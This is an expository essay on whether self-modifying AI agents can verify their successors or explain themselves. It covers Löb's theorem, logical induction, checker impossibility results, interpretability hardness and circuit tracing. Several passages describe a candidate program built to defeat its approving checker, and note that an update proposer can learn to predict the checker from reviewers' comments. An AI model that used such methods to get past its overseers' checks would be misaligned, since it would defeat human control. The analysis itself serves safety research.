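Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that may take a certain action once it has verified a sentence *A*. To save time, it builds an assistant that uses the same system *S*, and the assistant reports that it has proved *A*. The machine still can't act, because it knows only that *A* is provable in *S* (□*A*) and has no general way to infer *A* from that. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows that every line will be correct.

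The machine can't rely on its own future proofs either. It may have a short proof that a proof of *A* exists, even though the proof of *A* is too long for anyone to write out.

Weaver shows that the problem remains for general statements even if the machine is programmed to treat □*A* as permission for anything that *A* permits. *S* can prove that, for every number *g*, it can prove that *g* doesn't encode a proof of 0 = 1. But it can't prove that no number encodes such a proof, because that would prove its own consistency. So the machine could prove that it can verify every case and still lack permission to act on the general rule.

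A successor makes this worse, because the agent has to decide whether to build it before it has produced any proofs to check. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The straightforward version fails for the following reason:

1. The agent uses a system *S*₁ and builds a successor only if *S*₁ proves that everything the successor does will be safe.
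2. The successor uses a system *S*₂ and takes an action *b* only if *S*₂ proves that *b* is safe.
3. The agent can't examine all the successor's future actions, so it needs a general argument that any action *S*₂ proves safe really is safe.
4. *S*₁ must therefore prove "if *S*₂ proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe" for every possible action *b*.
5. If *S*₂ is the same system as *S*₁, Löb's theorem implies that *S*₁ already proves every possible action safe, including the disastrous ones.
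6. The agent therefore needs a successor with a weaker system. For instance, *S*₁ could be *S*₂ plus the principle that whatever *S*₂ proves is true.
7. The successor faces the same problem when it wants to build its own successor, so the systems get weaker with each generation.

Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each *T*ₖ₊₁ be *T*ₖ plus the principle that whatever *T*ₖ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₃ can approve a successor that uses *T*₂. After two more such generations, the agent uses *T*₀ and can't approve even a successor that uses *T*₀.

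The successor is weaker only in its axioms. It could have better algorithms, faster hardware and far more knowledge of the world. The decline could also be slow, since the first agent could start with *T*₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and approve a billion generations. But the number of generations is still finite, and no agent in the series can approve a successor that trusts proofs as much as it does.

The agent could instead build a successor that uses the same system, *S*, without proving that *S* is sound. The agent already acts on what *S* proves, so if *S* is unsound, it has a problem whether or not it builds a successor. People do much the same when they rely on mathematics whose consistency they can't prove without stronger assumptions. But an agent that requires a proof before every change can't use this argument. Its designer would have to write an exception into its rules, and a badly written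 exception could allow successors that don't deserve the same trust.

### Partial escapes from Löb's theorem

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, made successor trust part of its research programme. In MIRI's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares note that an agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, as with the chess program's planned fourth version, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. They argue that the usual theory of expected utility maximisation doesn't reflect this, and study agents that rely on formal proofs instead. They think real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but regard proof as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

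MIRI's research agenda uses two military systems to illustrate the difficulty. Existing techniques might verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement. It would be much harder to verify an AI general that runs a whole war, because its value lies in devising strategies that nobody has thought of.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing truth with probability. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for all its own sentences. They showed that an agent can nevertheless have consistent probabilities *P* for sentences about *P* itself, with the following property for every sentence *A* and all fractions *a* and *b*:

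If *a* < *P*(*A*) < *b*, then *P*(*a* < *P*(*A*) < *b*) = 1

The agent is therefore certain of any true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two fractions, but it may be wrong about the exact value. Suppose *G* is a sentence equivalent to "*P*(*G*) is less than 1". If *P*(*G*) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of that and so certain of *G*, which is a contradiction. So *P*(*G*) is 1, and the agent is wrongly certain that *P*(*G*) is less than 1. The error is smaller than any positive fraction, because the agent is also certain that *P*(*G*) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on.

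This approach gives up exact self-knowledge. The proof shows only that suitable probabilities exist, not how to compute them. Soares and Fallenstein write in the research agenda that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method for handling uncertainty that comes from a lack of time to think. For example, you can know exactly which program will compute the 87,653rd digit of π and still not know whether the digit is odd. Similarly, an agent can have its successor's full code and still not know what the successor will do.

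Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 50 percent will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a reasonably efficient program can generate will make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. If the reasoner kept pricing one type of true statement at 30 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying shares in such statements. To avoid this, the reasoner has to learn patterns in mathematics, often long before it can prove the statements involved.

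Its future self will have learned more of these patterns, so a logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. Let *P*ₙ be its probabilities on day *n* and let *m* be a later day. Roughly,

*P*ₙ(*A* given that *P*ₘ(*A*) > *p*) ≳ *p*

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If the reasoner learns today that it will later be more than 90 percent confident of *A*, it should now be at least about 90 percent confident. This resembles the forbidden principle □*A* → *A*, but with a high probability in place of certainty. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, points out that the present self has only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. A sharp cut-off at exactly 90 percent would allow paradoxes like the one about *G*.

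Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A more serious limit for self-redesign is that the future self in the theorem is the same algorithm after more computation, not a successor with a new architecture. The theorem also covers only the reasoner's future beliefs, not its goals or actions.

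Weaver's proposal keeps formal proof but replaces truth with "assertibility", the property of having a perfect rational justification. In his system, you can infer "*A* is assertible" from *A*, but you can't generally infer *A* from "*A* is assertible". The system can then prove that all its theorems are assertible and that its consistency is assertible. If the arithmetic it starts from is sound, it never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. However, the agent must be willing to act on assertible statements without a proof that they are true, and it can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

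*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the goal of exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. That may be enough for an agent that can correct its mistakes at the end of each period, but the agent can still make an irreversible mistake before the period ends.

### A candidate that defeats its checker

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider any automatic procedure for approving updates, whether or not it uses proofs. A checker *V* receives the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. A program's true score *J* is 1 if the program, given input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise *J* is 0. The checker is sound if it accepts only candidates with a higher true score than *p*, and complete if it accepts all such candidates.

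Their first theorem is that no checker can be both. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so *J*(*p*) = 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate *q* that can use its own text to do the following:

1. Run *V* on *p* and *q*.
2. Output 0 if *V* accepts *q*, and 1 if *V* rejects it.

If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than *p*, so *V* isn't sound. If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is better than *p*, so *V* isn't complete.

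The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some program scores higher than another. For such scores, the theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do. For a fixed program *p*, "better than *p*" is a behavioural property.

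Moser and colleagues extend the result to an apparently easier task, in which a searcher only has to pick one program that improves on *p* from a list of candidates, whenever the list contains one. The searcher can even read the code that generates the list. They construct a list whose first candidate outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 otherwise, and whose other candidates are all copies of *p*. If the searcher chooses the first candidate, that program is no better than *p*, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

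Randomness doesn't help either. If a checker uses coin tosses and is wrong at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program can try all the possible tosses and take the majority answer. That program would be a sound and complete checker, which can't exist. Keeping the checker's code secret may stop an attacker from constructing *q*, but the checker would still fail if given *q*.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. The Gödel machine is a more useful example because it accepts only rewrites proved to be improvements. Moser and colleagues show that any checker of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A computer can list all the provable improvements by going through every possible proof, but it can't list all the true ones. Some updates are improvements only because the old program never outputs 1, and no general method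 can list all the programs that never output 1.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, draws a broader conclusion from Rice's theorem. He argues that no computable procedure, including one inside the agent, can soundly and completely certify general intelligence, and that self-improvement based on such certificates is therefore ill-posed. But an agent that wants a better successor doesn't need a test that separates all generally intelligent programs from all others. It could use one that sometimes rejects good candidates.

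*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can determine for every self-modifying system whether a safety property will survive its next modification. It concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. The theorem supports this conclusion only if the certifier must assess any system it is given. An agent can make only changes that come with a proof that they preserve the property, and its behaviour can keep changing in all other respects.

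Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second general AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would need supervision too. But the supervisor needs much less ability if the supervised system has to supply the proofs, because a fairly small program can check each step of a proof even if finding it took great intelligence.

### Tests with a time limit

Guarantees become possible again if programs are scored over a limited time. Moser and colleagues give each program *T* steps to output 1, consider at most *B* candidates, and limit the time for generating each one. A searcher can then run each candidate in turn for *T* steps and return the first that scores higher than the current program. Any program it returns is therefore an improvement on the limited score, and it finds an improvement whenever one of the *B* candidates is better and the generator produces them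 all in time.

The self-defeating candidate is harmless here because it would have to run the searcher in order to do the opposite of what the searcher decides. The searcher takes more than *T* steps, so the candidate would run out of time and score 0.

The guarantee applies only to the limited score, however. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and a program gets one point for each task on which it eventually outputs 1. The starting program solves all ten but takes slightly longer than the time limit. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and makes it fail on another:

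| Update | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A checker that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all five updates, but the program ends up half as good as it was because the test scores a slow success the same as a failure. None of the programs refers to itself or is designed to fool the checker.

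Moser and colleagues designed the series to make this happen, so it doesn't show how often real updates would behave this way. They suggest an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss in this case. But some important effects of a change, such as whether an agent's successor keeps a promise for thirty years, may take longer to appear than any test the agent can practically run.

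### Programs built so that someone can check them

Rice's theorem and the theorems of Moser and colleagues concern methods that must work on every possible program. An agent that designs its own successor can choose which programs to consider. For example, no general method can determine whether any given program will stop, but a program will always stop if it is written in a language where every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs this way.

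A leading example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls how other programs use the computer's memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools, while designing and writing the kernel took a little over two. The proof assumed, among other things, that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct, although later work removed the need to trust the compiler.

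The developers of the seL4 microkernel designed it with its correctness proof in mind. Even so, one large revision during the project took several months to design and write, then one and a half to two person-years to verify. An agent that redesigned itself every week would need proofs that took much less work.

At the same rate of effort, a program with a million lines would need about 2,300 person-years. Current AI systems are even harder to verify, because their abilities depend mostly on billions or trillions of learned numbers that nobody arranged to make proof easy. An agent could limit the work by proving only what it most needs to guarantee. For example, to guarantee a spending limit, it could verify the small program that handles every payment and prove that no payment can bypass it, without verifying the rest of its mind.

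The agent could also refuse candidates that run its checker, which would exclude the self-defeating program *q*. This rule is harder to enforce on systems that learn. Moser and colleagues point out that whatever proposes the updates can learn to predict the checker from earlier decisions or from a reviewer's comments, without running the checker's code.

AI is already making proofs easier to produce. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that solving a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof verified by the proof checker Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Moser and colleagues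 also provide Lean versions of their main theorems. If AI made proofs a thousand times faster, work that took 20 years would take about a week.

The practical limit on self-verification is therefore at least shifting, and it might be temporary for many useful properties. The logical limit is permanent. However easy proofs become to produce, a consistent system still can't prove its own consistency, and no checker can be both sound and complete for all programs. An agent would have to take its basic proof system on trust and reject some good changes.

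Even if proofs become easier to find, an agent must still specify what to prove. A conjecture such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis already has a precise statement, as does the requirement that a payment program stay within its budget. An agent that wants its successor to remain honest needs an equally precise definition of honesty. If its own honesty comes from millions of learned numbers, the agent may have trouble writing that definition until it can explain what those numbers do.

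## Whether a mind can explain a system as complex as itself

An old argument holds that no mind can fully explain itself, because a mind has to be more complex than anything it explains.

### Hayek's argument

In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Friedrich Hayek makes this argument in roughly five steps:

1. To explain something, a brain builds a model of it from elements whose behaviour in different circumstances it already knows.
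2. Building a model is a form of classification, since the brain has to respond differently to different combinations of elements.
3. The complexity of an object is the number of heads under which the brain classifies it, such as its colour, weight and shape.
4. The complexity of a classifying apparatus is the number of different responses it can give.
5. To tell apart all the objects that differ under at least one head, an apparatus needs many more responses than there are heads.

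Hayek concludes that an apparatus is always more complex than the objects it classifies. A brain can therefore fully explain only things simpler than itself.

Sorting objects by *n* yes-or-no questions gives 2ⁿ possible kinds of object, so 20 questions give 1,048,576. Hayek's simplest example is a machine that sorts objects by length. The machine has to respond differently to many lengths, although each object has only one.

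Hayek believes people can partly understand the brain through an "explanation of the principle", a general account of how things of some kind work. Someone can understand clocks in this way without being able to predict how fast a particular clock will run. He also accepts that a more complex brain might explain ours, although it couldn't explain itself, and that people might build a machine that reproduces a brain and predicts what it will do. Lewis (2017) describes Hayek's main argument against reducing the mind to physics as computational, which fits these concessions because the obstacle is the brain's limited capacity.

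The argument fails as a proof because it measures complexity in two ways. A machine that distinguishes 1,048,576 kinds of object might consist of just 20 detectors, each answering one yes-or-no question. Its complexity is over a million if you count its possible responses, but a short list of parts describes it completely. Kleene's recursion theorem also shows that a program can take its own full text as an input, so it can analyse something exactly as complex as itself.

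It is still true that no agent could have a different explanation ready for every possible agent of its own size. For example, three yes-or-no properties define 8 kinds of object, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort those kinds into two piles. Each way is a different possible sorter, and a sorter with only 8 responses can't have a separate response ready for each of the 256. This narrower claim doesn't rule out self-understanding, because an agent has to explain only one agent to understand itself.

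Hayek also sets a high standard for a detailed explanation, which has to predict the particular results of the brain's operations. An agent often needs less detail than that. A chess program's explanation of why it keeps giving up its bishops has to go beyond how chess programs work in general, but it doesn't have to predict every move. Hayek regards the difference between principle and detail as one of degree, and his argument doesn't determine how detailed a brain's explanation of itself can be.

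He does object to explaining a mind one piece at a time, because he thinks each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others. Fully explaining one would therefore require explaining them all. This is partly an empirical claim about how much the parts of a mind depend on each other, which may differ between minds.

### The Munchausen obstacle

Yampolskiy's Munchausen obstacle is the possibility that the intelligence needed to understand a system grows exponentially with the system's complexity. It doesn't require an explainer to be more complex than what it explains. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. He adds that people have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't know how it produces their intelligence. Nobody knows how far above human ability an AI would have to be to overcome this "complexity barrier".

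These examples don't show that the difficulty grows faster than intelligence does. A squirrel can't explain its own brain because it has no language, instruments or science, not because its brain is too complex. It can't explain a worm's brain either. The human example shows that one species hasn't yet explained itself, and a single case can't settle the dispute over how the difficulty changes with intelligence.

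Better evidence would come from measuring how much work it takes to explain each of a series of increasingly complex minds. Nobody has such measurements, but people have tried to explain some systems far simpler than a human brain, and have found it hard even with a detailed record of how the system is built.

### A complete record of a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which powered early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed its circuits and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect, which made it possible to simulate the chip well enough to run video games. The simulation produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, giving the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, a more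 complete record than neuroscientists have for any brain.

Jonas and Kording treated three games as the chip's behaviours and removed its transistors one at a time. They found that 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games and 1,565 for none. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

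Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen was bright, although the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting its brightness. A technique that summarises the whole chip's activity in a few signals found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but these reveal little about how the chip processes information.

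Engineers instead explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and each gate contains a few transistors. A student can learn how the chip works from this description while mostly ignoring the individual transistors.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) attributes the failure to the lack of a theory about which structures do which jobs, and argues that much research on AI systems repeats the mistake. The experiment shows that a complete record of a system doesn't by itself explain it, though better methods might still succeed. Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while the games were starting up, and they suggest that they would have learned more from simpler tasks that each use a single function.

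The chip was also an easy case in one respect. A small team had designed it out of modules with clear purposes, so a short explanation existed, although the methods failed to find it. Systems produced by evolution or machine learning may not have a short explanation.

### The wiring of a roundworm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so by Hayek's standard people should have more than enough capacity to explain a worm. Yet *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) reports that the functions of many of the worm's neurons are still unknown. It does find that the wiring divides into ten communities of neurons, which roughly match broad types of behaviour.

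The worm is weaker evidence than the chip because a wiring map isn't a complete record. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated single neurons in 113 worms and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses agreed poorly with a model based on the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons, often ones they aren't wired to. Mutant worms that lack much of this signalling matched the model better, though still poorly. A digital agent that can read its own weights doesn't have this gap, so it is more like someone studying the chip.

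Models of the worm can now reproduce specific behaviours, but working out function from structure remains unsolved, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Reproducing a behaviour can also be a poor test of understanding. *The digital sphinx* (2026) describes a simulation that connects a worm's wiring to a fly's body and trains an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walks very realistically, yet the model explains neither animal. An agent could likewise mistake a model that reproduces its behaviour for an explanation of itself.

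### Proving that no leaner version exists

Suppose an agent has explained enough of itself to remove some waste and wants to know whether any is left. Three theorems limit what it can find out.

In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin studied *K*(*x*), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a text *x*. He proved that every consistent formal system *S* of the usual kind has a limit *L* with the following property:

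For every text *x*, *S* ⊬ *K*(*x*) > *L*

*S* can never prove that any particular text needs a program longer than *L* bits, although all but a finite number of texts do.

To see why, imagine a program that searches through every possible proof in *S* until it finds one showing that no program of a million bits or fewer can print a certain text, and then prints that text. This program might be only 5,000 bits long. If *S* contained such a proof, the program would find it and print the text. *S* could prove this too, by following the program's steps, and would then contradict itself.

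With a small change, the proof applies to what programs do as well as what they print. Suppose the short program searches for a proof that some program longer than a million bits is the smallest one with its behaviour, and then runs the program it finds. The short program would then behave exactly like the longer one while being much smaller, which contradicts the proof it found. So above a certain size, an agent can't prove that it is the smallest program that does what it does.

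A related theorem concerns compilers, the programs that translate and optimise code. No compiler can always find the smallest program equivalent to the one it receives. If one could, you could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program and input, and write a new program that runs them but prints nothing.
2. Give the new program to the compiler.
3. If the original runs forever, the compiler has to return the smallest program that loops forever in silence, which is a single short loop.
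4. If the original stops, the compiler has to return the smallest program that stops without printing anything, which is a different program.
5. You can tell which one you have by looking at it.

Computer scientists call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers, because there is always a better compiler to write.

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For one such problem, if a program takes *T* steps, another takes at most about log₂ *T* steps on all but a finite number of inputs. A calculation of a million steps would come down to about 20, unless its input was one of the exceptions. That faster program can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end. Blum constructed these problems for the proof, so ordinary tasks may well have a fastest program.

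An agent therefore can't, in general, prove that no shorter version of itself exists, or that no faster one does. This limit is permanent. Yampolskiy suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems that reach it will shrink their code until they find the smallest program with that level of ability. They might find it, but if that program were above the size limit, they couldn't prove that it was the smallest.

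The limit matters less in practice than it might seem. The short program in the proof about behaviour would have to search through an enormous number of proofs before doing anything, so no agent would want to become it. An agent can also prove that some of its parts are as good as possible. Suppose one part sorts three items by comparing two at a time. No method can always do this with fewer than three comparisons, because two comparisons have only four possible results and three items can be in six different orders.

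### The difficulty of finding the parts that matter

Even when a computer can find the answer to a question about a mind, the search may take too long. Computer scientists call a problem easy, or "in P", if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*². A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all the others.

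*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies questions that researchers ask about neural networks. The networks studied are multi-layer perceptrons, a simple type that is also a component of language models. A circuit is any subset of a network's neurons.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to every input in one group and to none in another? | Easy |
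| Can a circuit of at most *k* neurons reproduce the network's output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Can a circuit of at most *k* neurons reproduce its output on every input? | Complete for a class above NP |
| Would removing some set of at most *k* neurons change the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Which circuit reproduces the output on one input, and which of its neurons can it not lose? | Easy |

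The last question is easy because the circuit doesn't have to be small. You can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. That neuron is essential to the remaining circuit, but many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a leading automated method also removes one component at a time, so it is better suited to finding this kind of circuit than to finding the smallest one.

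They also think the gap between one input and every input helps explain why some circuits seem right in tests and then fail elsewhere. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) describes a program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image. Eleven of the blocks were enough to preserve all its decisions on 510 test images, but it needed 15 to preserve them across all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible combinations of block values. An agent that relied on the tests would have removed four blocks that matter on other inputs.

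Simas could settle the question because the program was a decision tree, whose structure lets one check every combination without going through them one by one. For an arbitrary circuit of logic gates, proving that a single input is unnecessary is as hard as proving that an NP-complete problem has no solution. The proof has to cover every case, whereas one pair of cases can show that an input matters.

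### What the hardness results assume

The results on circuits depend on an unproved conjecture about how long calculations take, but the theorems of Chaitin and Blum and the compiler theorem don't. If P equals NP, every question in the table is easy in the technical sense, including the one in the class above NP. Most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ, but the question is still open.

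Some of the results need a stronger assumption. Adolfi and colleagues show that finding small circuits stays hard even for networks with few layers, in the sense that the work required by any method grows rapidly with something besides the number of layers. This result depends on the conjecture that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are different. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this conjecture, so the refutation of the hypothesis removed an important reason to believe the conjecture but did not disprove it.

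The refutation also means that nobody can cite the hypothesis as a reason to expect circuit problems to take exponential time. These problems may still be hard, because a method for 3-SAT can be faster than exponential and still take far too long. Translating a question about circuits into 3-SAT can also make it bigger. If a network with *n* neurons became a formula with *n*² variables, a method that took 2^√*m* steps on *m* variables would still take 2ⁿ steps.

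All these results concern the worst case. An NP-hard problem has some hard inputs, but it may still be easy on the inputs people care about. Engineers routinely solve logic problems with huge numbers of variables when they check chip designs, although the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the software that solves these problems to answer some questions about circuits.

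They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the questions easier, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't work as expected. These failures are evidence about today's methods as well as today's networks. Most of the hardness results are also about finding small or minimal circuits, but an explanation, such as a textbook on the 6502 processor, can be useful without being the shortest possible.

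Unlike someone studying a brain, an agent can also build itself so that the hard cases don't arise. Simas advises designers to preserve the structure that makes a system checkable, since rediscovering it may take a great deal of work.

### Higher-level descriptions

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter accepts that a mind may never represent itself completely, but thinks it might still understand itself at a higher level, using concepts that don't appear in a description of its neurons. He bases this idea on Gödel's proof. Gödel's unprovable sentence can be read as a statement about numbers, but the reason it has no proof becomes clear only when you read it as a statement about its own provability.

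The microprocessor supports Hofstadter's point, since "fetch an instruction" is a far more useful idea than a list of transistor voltages. Coarse-graining can also give simple large-scale laws for a system with complicated details. But neither example shows that every mind has a good higher-level description. A network that stores a million unrelated facts may have no simple account of those facts, even if it looks them up by a simple method.

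A higher-level description saves the most work when a system is modular, meaning its parts interact in only a few ways. Modularity is the main reply to Hayek's claim that you have to explain all of a mind to explain any of it. An adder in the 6502 also gets its importance from the rest of the chip, but an engineer can explain it fully by describing which signals go in and which come out.

Hayek gives another example of how much external memory can help. A calculating machine whose display stops at 999,999,999 can't show how many different calculations it can perform, because there are half a billion ways to reach that total alone by adding two different numbers. With a roll of paper, however, it could print the count a few digits at a time. As Yampolskiy argued, any memory an agent uses becomes part of the agent. But a billion identical memory cells add very little new to explain, even though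 they greatly increase the number of states the agent can be in.

Copies help for a similar reason. A thousand identical copies can do a thousand times as much work on explaining the one design they share. They gain less if the parts of the design interact so much that no copy can study one part without the other copies' results.

An agent could also explain its predecessor first. By Hayek's reasoning, a mind can explain a simpler one but not itself, so each more complex version of the agent could explain earlier versions but not the current one. How far the agent's understanding lags depends on how it made the new version. If version 10 is version 9 with twenty deliberate changes, an agent that can explain version 9 only has to explain the changes and their side effects. If the agent trained version 10 from scratch, the old explanation may be almost useless.

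### A toy model

Invented numbers can illustrate how much modularity matters. Suppose an agent has 1,000 parts, and to explain one part it must check how that part interacts with each of the 1,000, including itself. Explaining the whole agent then takes a million checks. If the agent can make 400 checks for each part it has, or 400,000 in all, it can explain 400 parts, or 40 percent of itself.

Now the agent grows to 10,000 parts, and the number of checks it can afford grows in proportion, to 4 million. Each part needs 10,000 checks, so the whole agent needs 100 million. It can still explain only 400 parts, which is now 4 percent. In general, if the effort needed is *aC*² for an agent of complexity *C*, and the effort available is *bC*, the share it can explain is

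*bC* / *aC*² = *b* / *aC*

as long as this is no more than 1. A tenfold rise in complexity cuts the share to a tenth.

The result changes if the parts form separate blocks of 100 and each part interacts only with its own block. Each part then needs 100 checks, however big the agent is:

| Agent | Parts | Checks needed | Checks available | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every part interacts with every other | 1,000 | 1 million | 400,000 | 40% |
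| Every part interacts with every other | 10,000 | 100 million | 4 million | 4% |
| The same, with ten copies sharing the work | 10,000 | 100 million | 40 million | 40% |
| Separate blocks of 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 100% |
| Separate blocks of 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 100% |

Real blocks interact a little. If the agent also needs one check for each pair of blocks, it can explain all of itself until it has about 6 million parts. Beyond that, the share of itself it can explain starts to fall. It can postpone this decline by grouping blocks into larger blocks, as the 6502's designers did with gates, adders and the arithmetic unit.

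The model leaves out a lot. In Yampolskiy's exponential version, the effort needed would grow much faster than in the quadratic one. If it doubled with every 1,000 extra parts, growing from 1,000 parts to 10,000 would multiply it by 512, while the effort available rose only tenfold. But the effort needed to explain a given system is fixed in the model, and a more intelligent agent might find methods that need fewer checks.

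So the model can't predict whether a superintelligence would understand itself, but it does show that the answer could depend as much on the agent's design as on its intelligence. Researchers can use today's AI systems to investigate how far the parts of a trained network can be separated.

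## How well present AI systems are understood, by people and by themselves

Developers have a complete record of a language model's computations but no explanation for most of what it does. Jonas and Kording were in much the same position with the 6502 chip, although the chip had designers who knew what each part was for, and nobody designed the inner workings of a language model.

### How a trained network differs from written code

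A programmer who writes a chess program decides what each line does, but the developers of a language model choose its architecture and write a procedure for training it. The model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights, which training adjusts slightly, over and over, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the strategies models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

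A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which a stack of layers updates. Attention layers move information between tokens, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token's information separately. The last layer's activations determine which token the model produces next.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from these numbers what algorithms the model uses. Researchers usually look for features, which are patterns of activation that represent something, such as Texas or a rhyme, and then for circuits, the routes by which features affect each other and the answer. The main obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons,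 so it spreads each concept across many of them.

### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's main method in 2025 was to replace the confusing parts of a model with a more readable substitute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe roughly the following steps:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from millions of features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token.
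2. For a particular prompt, add error terms that make up any difference between the substitute and the original.
3. Trace how the active features affect each other and the answer, and remove those with little effect.
4. Test the resulting diagram by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than Jonas and Kording got by removing transistors, because the explanation predicted a specific new answer as well as the loss of the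 old one.

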